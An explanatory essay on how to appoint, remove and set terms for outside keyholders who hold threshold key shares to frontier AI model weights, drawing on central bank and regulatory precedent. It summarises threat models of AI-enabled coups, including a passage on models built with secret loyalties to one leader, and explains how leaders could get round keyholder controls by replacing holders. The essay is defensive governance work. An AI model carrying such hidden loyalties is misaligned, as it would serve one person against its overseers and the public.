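# Appointment and removal protections for keyholders of AI model weights

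## What a keyholder does, and the three kinds of office to learn from

A keyholder, also called a custodian, is a person or body that holds one share of the cryptographic key to an AI model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Under the keyholder proposal, a company would encrypt the weights of its most powerful models and divide the key among several holders. A set number of them, the threshold, would have to agree before anyone could use or move the weights. Appointment and removal protections are the rules on who picks the keyholders, how long they serve, and who may dismiss them and on what grounds. The custody charter is the document that contains those rules, whatever its legal form.

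The rules for appointing and removing keyholders matter as much as the encryption, because a valid key share works no matter who holds it. A chief executive who can fire a reluctant keyholder and appoint a more compliant one doesn't need to break the encryption. Central bankers, regulators and government watchdogs have faced a version of this problem for decades, so their terms of office are useful to anyone drafting or judging a charter.

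### Why guard the weights, and why from the company's own leaders

A large AI model is mostly one very big file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust billions of these numbers to improve the model's output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts, treats the weights as the asset to defend, partly because they are expensive to produce. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model and avoids the monitoring and usage limits that the company applies to its customers. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also links unauthorized changes to the weights to degraded performance and targeted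 attacks.

Weights are also easier to guard than the rest, because the file runs to terabytes and few jobs require anyone to read all of it. The model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

Most of this security work is designed to stop outsiders or disgruntled or bribed employees. RAND's catalog of attacks has a short entry on access that a company's own executives approve, perhaps covertly and for money, but its only example is an FBI wiretapping tool. Yet at the third of RAND's five security levels, anyone who wants to copy the full weights needs approval from several people each time, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. This is a sensible protection against a rogue engineer, but it does much less to stop a rogue executive.

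*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that the chief executives, senior executives and controlling owners of companies that build frontier models are a threat in their own right. Seizing a country has always taken many people, and soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to help. AI that outperforms the best human experts would remove that check. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. A chief executive could direct those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until some of them ran military equipment. Or a handful of people could keep for themselves AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought regards leaders inside AI projects as the greatest source of risk for secret loyalties, and concludes that security has to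 hold against even the most senior insiders. Among other measures, it suggests requiring permission from several parties before anyone can reach a model without guardrails. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to taking power. Keyholders whom the chief executive can dismiss at will would be among the easiest to remove.

The argument is about what would become possible, not what any lab leader has done. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more capable than what existed then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a related concern about a more ordinary practice. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and the governance of that use "appears absent", so power could build up unnoticed.

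A lock on the weights would not stop a leader from using a model through its ordinary, approved interface, which could do a great deal of harm. RAND notes that even its most hardened storage design gives no protection against abuse of legitimate interfaces. Five people also cannot approve every query to a model with millions of users, so keyholder consent makes most sense for rarer events, such as copying the full weights to a new site, loading them onto machines without monitoring, or retraining the model to drop its restrictions. RAND sketched a sealed device that would suit this division because it can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights, though in 2024 RAND knew of no existing version. A charter has to list the events that need consent, because keyholders cannot refuse anything left off the list, however well protected they are.

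### Five of seven

Suppose a company has seven keyholders and any five can unlock the weights. Twenty-one different groups of five are possible. If three keyholders refuse, the weights stay locked, because only four willing keyholders remain.

The key itself is just a large number, and the textbook method for splitting one, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides it in a curve. Take the polynomial

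f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴

where s is the key and a, b, c and d are random numbers (in practice all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime). Keyholder 1 receives the value f(1), keyholder 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(7). Five points determine a curve of this type completely, so any five keyholders can work out f and read off f(0), which is s. With four points, every possible value of s still fits equally well. Four keyholders who pool their shares therefore learn nothing at all about the key, which is a stronger property than merely finding it hard to guess.

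Newer custody designs come with similar guarantees. In *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), an attacker who has corrupted fewer than the threshold number of parties can neither produce a valid authorization nor learn anything about the secrets not yet in use. Once they reach the threshold, they can authorize whatever they like, which the paper counts as intended behavior. By that standard, a company that has put its own people into five of the seven seats is an authorized user. The design also ties each approval to a single operation, so nobody can reuse it, and makes every contribution traceable to a registered member. This helps auditors, but it also lets lab leaders work out who withheld approval.

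Three of the seven keyholders can block the lab leaders by refusing, but the leaders can overcome that by replacing just one of them. The four willing keyholders are one short of the five needed, so one willing replacement is enough, and the leaders can choose whichever of the three is easiest to remove. Each further refusal requires one more replacement: with r refusals, the leaders need r − 2 replacements, so if all seven refuse, they need five.

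Dismissing keyholders does not by itself help them, though, as long as the threshold stays at five. With one seat empty, any two of the six remaining keyholders can block access by refusing. With two seats empty, every remaining keyholder has a veto. With three seats empty and their shares gone, nobody can open the lock again. At its highest security level, RAND wants no recovery system for a lost key, so that the data "are lost forever". A company that could permanently lose an expensive model has an honest reason to want vacancies filled quickly, and a dishonest leader could use that reason as a pretext.

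### What it takes to replace a keyholder

A successor needs a new share of the key. The company cannot issue one by itself unless whoever first generated the key kept a copy, which a charter should forbid. Normally, issuing a share takes at least as many existing holders as unlocking the weights does.

In the usual procedure, called resharing, each of five current holders uses a fresh random curve to split their share into seven pieces, one for each member of the new group. Each new member then combines the five pieces they receive into a new share. The key never appears in one place during this process. The new shares lie on a new curve that still passes through s at zero, and they cannot be combined with old shares to recover the key.

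However, any five of the old shares still yield the key, so the holders must destroy them. Once three of the seven are gone, the remaining four are too few to recover the key. Proving to others that one has deleted a share is close to impossible, which is an argument for keeping shares inside devices that never reveal them.

So re-issuing a share takes five cooperating keyholders, just as unlocking does. The charter can provide that a dismissal takes effect only when the other keyholders issue the new share. In the earlier case, three keyholders refuse and the lab leaders announce that one of them is dismissed. Of the other six, four are willing and two are not, and four cannot issue a share. The dismissed keyholder stays in office, with a working share, unless one of the two remaining refusers agrees that the dismissal is right. But the same two could also shield a colleague who has taken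 a bribe or stopped turning up.

Not every system has this property. *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026) describes a design, meant for uses such as corporate treasuries, that makes a separate sealed copy of the root secret for every group entitled to open it. If any five of seven members could open it, the system would need 21 sealed copies. Destroying one member's secret factor disables the 15 copies that depend on it and leaves six working, so whoever can destroy a factor can remove a member without the other members' help. Replacing that member is harder, because someone would need access to the unsealed root secret to make 15 new copies.

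Simpler arrangements are even weaker. If the "threshold" is a rule in access-control software rather than a property of the key, an administrator who can edit the list of approvers can replace a keyholder in a minute. If a keyholder's share is stored on a company-owned device, the company can take the device back and give it to a successor, and the other keyholders may never find out. None of these arrangements helps if the company keeps a usable copy of the weights outside custody.

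### Still a proposal

As of December 2026, no AI company is publicly known to have given an outsider a share of the key to its weights. Companies instead use internal approval by more than one person.

Anthropic (2023), for example, described plans for multi-party authorization in October 2024 on the page for *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risk. Staff would need a hardware device, a written justification and an employee's approval to get temporary access to weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a tier of protection for more dangerous models, lists two-party authorization among the measures that protect the weights from non-state attackers. That same month, the company amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard does not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, who would presumably include a chief executive.

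Since then, the trend has been to take insiders more seriously, at least on paper. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the version in force from February 2026 recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders up to and including the CEO. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This gives the trustees real authority over outside review, but it does not extend to any key.

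The most detailed public standard also leaves control of the weights within the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that builds on RAND's highest security level, would require two people to authorize any operation on weights. At least one must be a custodian with the top grade of a vetting scheme that the company itself runs. The draft allows the company to enforce this rule with either split cryptographic keys or an approval workflow, but only split keys would give fellow custodians a say in a replacement. It also calls for an insider-threat program that suspends a person's access when signs of risk appear. This is a prudent defense against foreign spies, but the company could also use it to take the key from a custodian who keeps refusing the chief executive, without dismissing them.

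Other recent efforts address different problems. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, covers the Weight Custody Manifest from the firm OPAQUE, which restricts which machines may run the weights. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports on the pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress reports, but nobody announced a means of enforcement. The points Duball describes do not include outside keyholders.

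### Three offices that have to say no

There are no keyholders to study, so a drafter has to borrow, most obviously from public offices whose holders must sometimes refuse the people who appointed them. A central bank governor may keep interest rates high in an election year. An independent commissioner sits on a regulatory board that can rule against a president's friends. An inspector general investigates waste and abuse in their own government department. In each case, somebody powerful would like to be able to replace the officeholder with someone more agreeable, and the law makes that easier or harder mainly through its rule on removal.

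Under **at-will removal**, the person in charge can dismiss an office-holder for any reason or none. **For-cause removal** allows dismissal only on stated grounds, such as neglect of duty or serious misconduct. A **notice-and-reasons rule** allows dismissal on any grounds, but whoever dismisses the office-holder must announce it in advance and explain it. If a keyholder refuses to unlock the weights, at-will removal lets the chief executive dismiss them the same day and give the refusal as the reason. Under a notice-and-reasons rule, the chief executive can still give that reason, but the other keyholders, the board and perhaps the public have some weeks to react. Under for-cause removal, the refusal should not be a ground for dismissal, provided the rule is well drafted and someone other than the chief executive decides what counts as cause.

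The table sets out the legal terms for typical holders of the three offices, taken from the Federal Reserve Act, the Statute of the European System of Central Banks, the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Inspector General Act. In the central bank rows, "governor" means any member of the Federal Reserve's seven-seat board in the United States and the head of a national central bank in Europe.

| Office | Who appoints | Length of term | Grounds for removal | Who reviews a removal |
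|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank governor, United States (Federal Reserve Board) | President, with Senate consent | 14 years | "For cause", which the statute does not define | Courts, if the governor sues |
| Central bank governor, euro area (national central bank) | National authorities, under each country's own rules | At least 5 years | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job | Court of Justice of the European Union, on referral by the governor or the European Central Bank's Governing Council |
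| Independent commissioner, United States (Federal Trade Commission) | President, with Senate consent | 7 years | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, under the statute | Courts, if the commissioner sues |
| Inspector general, United States (larger agencies) | President, with Senate consent | No fixed term | Any, with 30 days' written notice and detailed reasons to Congress | Nobody reviews the merits; Congress receives the reasons |

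These terms set out legal independence, which is what the law promises, and in places it differs widely from actual independence, which is how freely the office-holder can act. All three American arrangements have come under strain since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed a large group of inspectors general without the required notice. His attempt to remove Governor Lisa Cook brought the phrase "for cause", which the law leaves undefined, before the Supreme Court. His dismissal of Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter raised the question of whether Congress may limit the President's power to remove a commissioner at all.

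Two differences limit what a drafter can copy from public offices. First, those offices rest on statutes and treaties, whereas a keyholder at a private company would depend on whatever contract, trust or corporate document creates the post, and lab leaders may have the power to amend it. Second, the harm done while a keyholder is out of office may be harder to undo. A central bank governor who sues and wins a year later can return to the same job, and the bank can reverse many of the poor decisions it may have made in the meantime. A keyholder who wins a year later may find that a successor helped unlock the weights on the first day, and no judge can recall copied files. A rule that keeps a keyholder in office during the dispute is therefore worth much more than one that offers reinstatement or damages at the end.

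## Deciding who appoints the keyholders

A rule that keeps a keyholder in office during a dispute limits removal but not appointment. Lab leaders who control appointments can sometimes get a friendlier keyholder without removing anyone, by waiting for the current one to retire, fall ill or reach the end of a term.

Limits on dismissal don't protect an official who resigns under pressure. In 2010, the governor of Ukraine's central bank, Volodymyr Stelmakh, resigned under pressure to make way for Serhiy Arbuzov, who had once run for a regional council and later became deputy prime minister and then prime minister. The bank's legal independence rose around the same time, as Baerg, Gray and Willisch point out in *Opportunistic, not Optimal Delegation* (2020). They found that 40% of governors in 29 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2012 had been politicians before they took the job, and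 that this share stayed roughly constant while the laws protecting central banks grew stronger. In 2020 another Ukrainian governor, Yakiv Smolii, resigned and blamed systematic political pressure. President Volodymyr Zelensky appointed a successor within weeks, according to GlobalCapital's *EM leaders bullying central bank governors are harming their countries*.

### Counting departures and counting allies

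The classic measure of political control over a central bank is the turnover rate, the average number of times a year that the bank changes governor. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti used it in 1992, reasoning that frequent changes let politicians pick governors who will do what they want. *Monetary Policy Shifts and Central Bank Independence* (Qureshi, 2017) gives average rates for 42 countries between 1972 and 2006. The average was 0.155 in advanced economies, or a new governor about every six and a half years, and 0.255 in developing ones, or a new governor about every four years. Argentina's rate was 0.8, or a new governor every fifteen months.

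The turnover rate of central bank governors is a crude measure of independence. It counts a governor who retires the same as one whom the president fired, and a pliable governor who stays for twenty years makes the bank look independent. High inflation may also cause turnover rather than result from it. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), which covers 137 countries, found that high inflation made a change of governor more likely, and concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence.

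Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, recorded separately whether each governor left early and whether the successor came from the executive branch. Qureshi, who reuses their data, counts an exit as early if it comes before the end of the governor's first official term. A successor counts as an ally if they worked within the past year for a ministry or top agency dealing with the economy, commerce, trade or industry. Vuletin and Zhu found that only early exits and replacements by allies raised inflation. Qureshi then fitted a model of the economy that makes the same distinction. He attributes about 25% of inflation volatility in developing countries, and about 15% in advanced ones, to these two kinds of change. He finds no effect in Britain or the United States.

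For a charter, this means ordinary turnover is fairly harmless as long as someone independent fills the seat. An ally appointed after a routine departure can do as much damage as one appointed after a firing.

### Stronger laws, friendlier governors

Most countries have strengthened their central bank laws since the 1980s, so we can see whether governments then chose different people. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) graded 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020 as pass or fail on three tests.

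A governor passed the first, biographical test if their previous job was not in the executive, their politics did not match the ruling party's and they had no relatives in it. About 44% passed. Shared politics was the most common tie, at 44.7% of appointments, while 26.8% of governors came straight from a job in the executive and only 3% had family ties. For the second test, the researchers searched English-language newspapers from the three months around each appointment for signs of a political motive, and 62.5% of governors passed. For the third, they emailed 587 academic economists to ask whether each governor in their country had been politically independent when appointed. Based on the 262 replies, 61.2% of governors passed. Each governor's score is the average of the three results, from 0 to 1, and the mean was 0.55.

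Central banks' legal independence rose steeply after 1997, but the scores for their governors' independence hardly changed. Ioannidou and colleagues found no relation between the two in rich or developing countries. They also found none when they looked only at the legal provisions on governors' appointment, term length and dismissal, which are the provisions closest to a custody charter.

The result changed when Ioannidou and colleagues separated central banks that controlled monetary policy from those that did not. Before a bank gained that control, protecting its governor made no clear difference to who got the job. Afterwards, stronger protection went with more political appointments. They explain this with the **seesaw effect**, an idea from a 2008 paper by Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubin and Robinson. If a reform takes away one means of control but leaves the balance of political power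 unchanged, politicians turn to another. A government has little reason to appoint an ally as governor if the governor must follow the finance ministry's orders anyway. It has much more reason when the governor sets interest rates and can't be fired, because its best chance to influence that person comes before the appointment.

The link between protection and political appointments was weaker in countries under outside pressure because they were trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These governments wanted something from outsiders who cared about the central bank.

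Populist governments seem to have made the same substitution. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, used data on about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor before the end of a term. But Ioannidou and colleagues found them more likely to appoint governors with political connections. Firing a governor can alarm investors, and Scheurer and colleagues note that it is visible and damaging to the government. They also found that legal independence tended to fall as populism rose within a country. A company could similarly weaken its keyholders' independence by amending its charter, without removing any of them.

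In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied departures and arrivals together, classifying 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They judged 38% of the changes politically motivated (48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies). Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the rest. In four emerging markets, at least three quarters of all changes were political, while eleven of the 28 central banks had no political changes. The share of political changes had no clear relation to a central bank's legal independence.

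One case, from India in 2016, involved no dismissal. For two decades, every governor of the Reserve Bank of India had received a two-year extension after an initial three-year term. Raghuram Rajan came under public attack in the weeks before his term was due to end, and left without an extension.

### How far the evidence carries over

Whether an appointment is political is a judgment, and the share counted as political depends heavily on who judges. In the data of Ioannidou and colleagues, about 38% of appointments fail the press test, 39% fail the expert test and 56% fail the biographical test. If failing any one test makes an appointment political, the share is 68%. Bolhuis and colleagues decided unclear cases by having all three authors read the news coverage, which is careful but still relies on three people's judgment.

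A tie to the appointer doesn't always produce obedience, either, and someone loyal to one government may cause trouble for the next. Yannis Stournaras went from finance minister to governor of the Bank of Greece in 2014, which makes his appointment clearly political by the biographical test. Prosecutors later brought a case against his wife, who was eventually found not guilty, and many people saw the case as a way of pressing him to resign.

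The studies also don't prove that protecting governors causes governments to appoint allies. Central bank reforms usually changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Governments short of money may also be more inclined both to appoint allies and to let inflation rise. Bond market evidence is less open to this objection because it covers only a few days. Ioannidou and colleagues found that when a new governor was one standard deviation more independent, two-year government bonds gained about 0.12% more in the eleven days around the announcement, so investors, at least, thought the choice of person mattered.

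I would put less weight on the finding that political changes were unrelated to legal independence overall.

Indexes of a central bank's legal independence cover its goals and its freedom to refuse loans to the government, as well as protections for its governor. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, coded the laws of 192 countries and found that reforms since 2000 strengthened the provisions on goals and lending but did not, on average, give governors more personal protection. The narrower test by Ioannidou and colleagues, which covers only the provisions about governors, is more useful for drafting keyholder protections.

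Companies also differ from governments, mostly in ways that make the problem worse. Elections replace the people who appoint central bank governors, and many governors outlast the politicians who chose them, as Bodea (2025) notes in *Trump's push to fire Fed governor threatens central bank independence*. But a founder with a controlling stake could appoint every keyholder for decades. Newspapers and bond traders also scrutinize a new governor from the first day, whereas few people may know a keyholder's name. However, a company can let outsiders appoint keyholders by signing a document, which is easier than changing a constitution.

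### Nomination and confirmation

The head of government, alone or with other members of the executive, appoints about 70% of the world's central bank heads, according to Bodea. A charter that followed this practice would let the chief executive choose the keyholders. The seesaw effect is a good reason not to follow it, because stronger protection against removal makes a loyal appointee more valuable to the chief executive.

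The most direct alternative is to have an outside body, such as a scientific academy or a committee created for the purpose, nominate keyholders. Facebook had to accept an independent nominating committee for its board's privacy committee in 2019. Outside nomination prevents lab leaders from simply naming a friend. But somebody has to choose the nominators, and if the company does so, or pays for their other work, it can still influence who becomes a keyholder. Outsiders may also know too little about AI to recognize when a confident candidate isn't capable.

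Companies will probably ask for a shortlist to keep some say in the appointment. Given three names, lab leaders will choose the person they expect to be easiest to deal with, but the nominators will have approved all three. A right to reject the whole list is more dangerous, because leaders who can use it without limit can keep sending lists back until one includes a friend. A charter should therefore allow at most one rejection.

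Under confirmation, the company proposes a candidate and a second body accepts or refuses. In the United States, the Senate has rejected unconventional or incompetent nominees to the Federal Reserve Board. Confirmation lets a company find people who understand its systems, and a public hearing gives outsiders a chance to raise awkward facts. But the second body can only refuse candidates, so after one refusal the company can propose someone equally loyal with a better résumé. Confirmation also adds little if the same people control both steps, as when a founder picks the candidate and controls the board that confirms them.

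The second body needs a binding vote, too. In 2000 the Czech president, Václav Havel, ignored the government's recommendations when he appointed Zdeněk Tůma as central bank governor. The government's anger and long newspaper coverage did not stop the appointment. For keyholders, it looks safer to let an outside body nominate candidates and give the company a limited right to refuse them than to let the company nominate and an outside body confirm, because the nominator decides what kind of candidate the other side can consider.

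### Dividing the seats among appointers

A charter can also let the company fill some seats and have a university, a regulator, an employee body or a civil society group fill others. Lab leaders would then have to win over several organizations instead of one.

The number of seats each appointer fills matters more than the variety of appointers. With seven keyholders and a threshold of five, a company that fills four seats needs only one of the three outsiders to agree. If it fills two, it needs three of the five outsiders. There is also reason to limit outside appointers, because any appointer with three seats could alone block both access and the issuing of a successor's share. A limit of two seats per appointer avoids both problems and requires at least four appointers. Two appointers acting together would still be one consent short of the threshold.

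The euro area offers some support for dividing appointments among several appointers. Each country chooses its own central bank governor, and the governors decide monetary policy together. Ioannidou and colleagues found that a governor's personal independence was less strongly related to inflation inside the euro area than outside it, though the two were still related. The comparison is loose because one friendly vote rarely changes the outcome in a large council, whereas a single friendly keyholder is decisive when four others are already willing.

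Finding four independent appointers may be the hardest part. Universities take research money from AI companies, cloud providers own stakes in them, and nonprofits accept donations from their employees. A government seat brings expertise and some public legitimacy, but it also gives the government a way to press for access for its own purposes. Keyholders who see themselves as delegates may vote as their appointers wish instead of judging the request.

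The remaining option is to let keyholders choose their own successors, much as some central banks' boards help choose the governor. This gives lab leaders no say in appointments after the first round, but it also excludes everyone else, so a group that starts out captured will stay captured.

### Who may serve

Eligibility rules exclude people with obvious ties to the company, whoever does the choosing. They are cheap, and outsiders can check them. How much they would catch is another matter. Bolhuis and colleagues compared the new governors in political and routine changes:

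| Incoming governor | Political changes | Routine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Career mainly in central banking | 32% | 56% |
| Career mainly in the private sector | 24% | 4% |
| Promoted from within the bank | 30% | 52% |
| Has a doctorate | 34% | 60% |
| Had been a minister | 22% | 18% |
| Party member when appointed | 30% | 4% |

A ban on former ministers would have excluded almost as many routine appointees as political ones. A ban on current party members would have been better targeted, but 70% of the political appointees would still have passed. Qualifications are not enough either. Bolhuis and colleagues classed 64% of the central bank governors appointed in political changes as orthodox on monetary policy, and inflation still tended to rise after those appointments.

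Copying the preference for insiders would be a mistake because a career employee of an AI company has worked for the people a keyholder may have to refuse, whereas a career central banker has usually worked at some distance from the government.

A charter can at least exclude current employees, directors, large shareholders and close relatives of lab leaders, along with anyone who depends on the company for much of their income. A cooling-off period extends the ban to people who left recently. Vuletin and Zhu's definition of an ally covers only the previous year, which catches only the clearest cases, and a charter could reasonably cover three or five. These restrictions shrink the pool of candidates, because many of the people who understand the technology have worked for one of a few companies or own their shares.

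A cooling-off period should also apply after a keyholder leaves. Arbuzov's rise to prime minister shows how much a government can offer a cooperative central bank governor, and an AI company can offer a keyholder a well-paid job or a block of shares. Banning former keyholders from taking either for several years removes the most obvious reward, although good candidates may want compensation for agreeing to the ban.

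Appointers could also consider keyholders from other countries. *Central bank independence: does the governor's passport matter?* argues that foreign governors widen the pool of candidates and are less beholden to domestic pressure groups. The same should be true of foreign keyholders, unless the company's home government objects on security grounds.

Eligibility rules cannot screen out candidates who sympathize with the appointer, and sympathy was the most common tie in Ioannidou and colleagues' data. Clear instructions may help where selection fails. In countries with an explicit inflation target, they found that a central bank governor's personal independence made no visible difference to inflation. A charter that states when keyholders must refuse would similarly give a sympathetic keyholder less room to favor the appointer. But while outsiders can look up the inflation rate, they will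 only know that a keyholder broke the rules if the charter requires a record of each decision.

### When a seat stays empty

Vacancies are common even in well-run institutions. In a 2021 survey by the trade publication Central Banking, 24 of the 30 central banks that answered had seen a governor leave early in the previous twenty years (*Governors at four in five central banks left before their term ended*). The sample is small and self-selected, but a body with seven keyholders should expect to fill seats regularly.

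If nominators are slow, or the company has rejected their candidate, lab leaders can use the risk of a permanent lockout as a pretext for appointing a keyholder themselves. To remove that pretext, the charter names a default appointer, a body that makes the choice if the position is still vacant after a deadline of perhaps 60 days.

A default appointer gives whichever side prefers it a reason to stall. If the choice passes to the company's board on day 60, the company will reject every candidate until then. If it passes to the nominators, they have no reason to propose anyone the company could accept. The default should therefore favor neither side. One solution is to pick by public lottery from a reserve list of people who have already gone through the full procedure. The list needs regular updating because people on it change jobs and acquire new ties, and some will no longer want the post.

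### The first slate

All of these rules can fail on the first day, because the company writes the charter, the outside bodies may not exist yet, and somebody has to hold the key. Lab leaders are the most likely people to choose the first seven keyholders, and they may in good faith ask people they know and trust.

Strong protection against removal then works in the leaders' favor. If an outside body later finds that a keyholder always does what the chief executive wants, it may have no grounds to dismiss them. The first slate can also obstruct its own replacement. If three of its seven members refuse to help issue a new share, a properly appointed outsider will not receive one. The charter should require keyholders to issue a share to any validly appointed successor, but a court may have to enforce that duty.

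The best safeguard is to appoint keyholders before creating the key. Under this rule, the company could not generate and split the key until outside appointers had filled at least five of the seven seats by the normal procedure. This would delay the scheme, possibly by many months, and in the meantime only the company's internal controls would protect the weights. A company adopting the scheme voluntarily may also lose interest while it waits.

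If the company won't wait, the charter can treat the first keyholders as temporary. They would serve short terms and could be reappointed only through the outside procedure, and full protection against removal would begin with their successors. The charter would still have to bar the company's leaders from dismissing the first keyholders. Otherwise the leaders could remove them at will while nobody else is watching closely. The company should also publish who proposed each keyholder and what ties that keyholder has to the company.

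Governments chose more independent central bank governors while they were seeking EU membership or IMF loans. This suggests that an investor, insurer, regulator or large customer who cares about custody of the weights should insist on independent first keyholders before signing a contract or granting an approval, when they have the most influence. They should ask then for the keyholders' names as well as the text of the charter.

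## Setting the length of terms and staggering them

An independent keyholder protects the weights only while in office, so a charter must also set how long each keyholder serves and when each seat becomes vacant.

A fixed term sets the end date before anyone knows which requests the keyholder will refuse. A long term makes lab leaders who want somebody else wait longer. A ban on reappointment means that a keyholder can't earn a second term by complying. Staggering, where terms end on different dates, prevents one set of leaders from filling every seat at once. Public offices combine these features in different ways:

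| Office | Term | Reappointment | When terms end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve governor (seven seats) | 14 years | Not after a full term, but possible after finishing someone else's | One every two years |
| Federal Trade Commissioner (five seats) | 7 years | Possible | On staggered dates |
| Executive board of the European Central Bank, or ECB (six seats) | 8 years | Never | Eight years after each member starts |
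| Inspector general | Usually none | Does not arise | No scheduled date |

The Federal Reserve says its long, staggered terms help insulate the board from day-to-day political pressure. A president who serves four years fills two of the seven seats on that schedule. The European Union's treaty relies more on banning reappointment. An inspector general usually has no fixed term, so one who resists pressure never has to seek reappointment. But a compliant one can stay for decades, and only the removal rule protects the independent ones.

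### Counting the expiries

Suppose lab leaders fill every vacancy with someone who will comply, nobody leaves early, and the other keyholders issue a share to each successor, as the charter requires. Five of the seven keyholders must approve, so if c of them already comply, the leaders need 5 − c more compliant keyholders.

If every seat that expires belongs to a refuser, each expiry adds one compliant keyholder and the leaders need 5 − c expiries. If the terms of the c compliant keyholders all end first, replacing them does not increase the number of compliant keyholders, and the leaders need c + (5 − c) = 5 expiries. The true number lies between these two. The table counts time from the day after an expiry.

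| Keyholders who already comply | Expiries needed | Wait with one expiry a year | Wait with one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 10 years |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 10 years |

Leaders who begin just before a term expires wait almost a full interval less than those who begin just after. If four keyholders already comply and a refuser's term is about to end, the leaders hardly wait at all.

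If seats expire in random order, the leaders need (5 − c) × 8/(8 − c) expiries on average, which is five, four and two for the three rows. But the order usually favors the leaders, because the keyholders they appointed hold the most recently filled seats, which expire last. Leaders who have filled the last two vacancies therefore need exactly three more.

This is the worst case because it lets the company fill every seat. If each appointer could fill at most two seats, the company's appointees could never supply five approvals.

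### Early departures

A long term doesn't stop keyholders from leaving early. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026), governors since 1936 have served an average of 6.8 years, less than half a full term, and a median of 5.2. Some resigned, and many had joined partway through someone else's term. With seven seats and an average stay of 6.8 years, a seat opens about once a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that one governor leaves in a typical year, twice the rate the schedule implies. If keyholders left at the same rate, their body would move from the right-hand column of the table to the one beside it, and a ten-year wait would shrink to about five.

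*Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) collected the dates of service of 684 former members of eleven American commissions. In its data, which go back to 1914, Federal Reserve governors served 6.6 years on average and Federal Trade Commissioners served 5.4. The governors' legal term is 14 years, twice the commissioners', but the governors stayed only about 14 months longer. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ in other ways, but it gives a drafter little reason to expect 14-year terms to keep keyholders in office much longer than seven-year terms would.

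Average tenure among commissioners other than chairs also fell, from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s. At that rate, a body of seven would have five vacancies in less than three years. Feinstein and Zaring suspect that commissioners leave partly because chairs and their staff have taken over much of the work. They suggest giving commissioners more authority, along with pay that rises with years of service or is deferred until they leave. Deferred pay could suit keyholders too, but the company should hand the money to a third party at the start so that the threat of losing it can't be used to pressure them.

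Appointers can also ask for a resignation. In 2011 France and Italy tried to get Lorenzo Bini Smaghi to give up his seat on the ECB's executive board. ForexLive reported the bank's reply that the treaty set an eight-year term, but Bini Smaghi resigned later that year.

The charter has to say how long a successor serves when a keyholder leaves early. At the Federal Reserve, a governor's successor finishes the old term, which keeps the expiries two years apart. At the ECB, each new Executive Board member starts a fresh eight-year term, so the expiry dates drift closer together. Based on the start dates listed by the Council of the EU, four of the board's six terms end between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, whereas even spacing would put one expiry every 16 months. If keyholders' terms were bunched like this, lab leaders who needed the support of three more keyholders could get it within a similar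 period.

Having a successor finish the old term is the better rule for keyholders, although it can leave the successor with only a few months in office. To avoid that, the charter can provide that when the remainder is short, say under two years, the successor is appointed at the outset for both the remainder and the next full term.

### Reappointment and expired terms

Central Banking's *Governance 2025* (2025) found that half of central banks allow their governors an unlimited number of terms. This would be a mistake for a keyholder, since a refusal in the last year of a term could prevent their reappointment.

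The European Court of Human Rights provides some direct evidence. Each member state has one judge there, who sits on every case involving that state. A 2010 reform ended reappointment for these judges. *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* (Stiansen, 2022) found that the change significantly reduced judges' tendency to favor the states that had nominated them.

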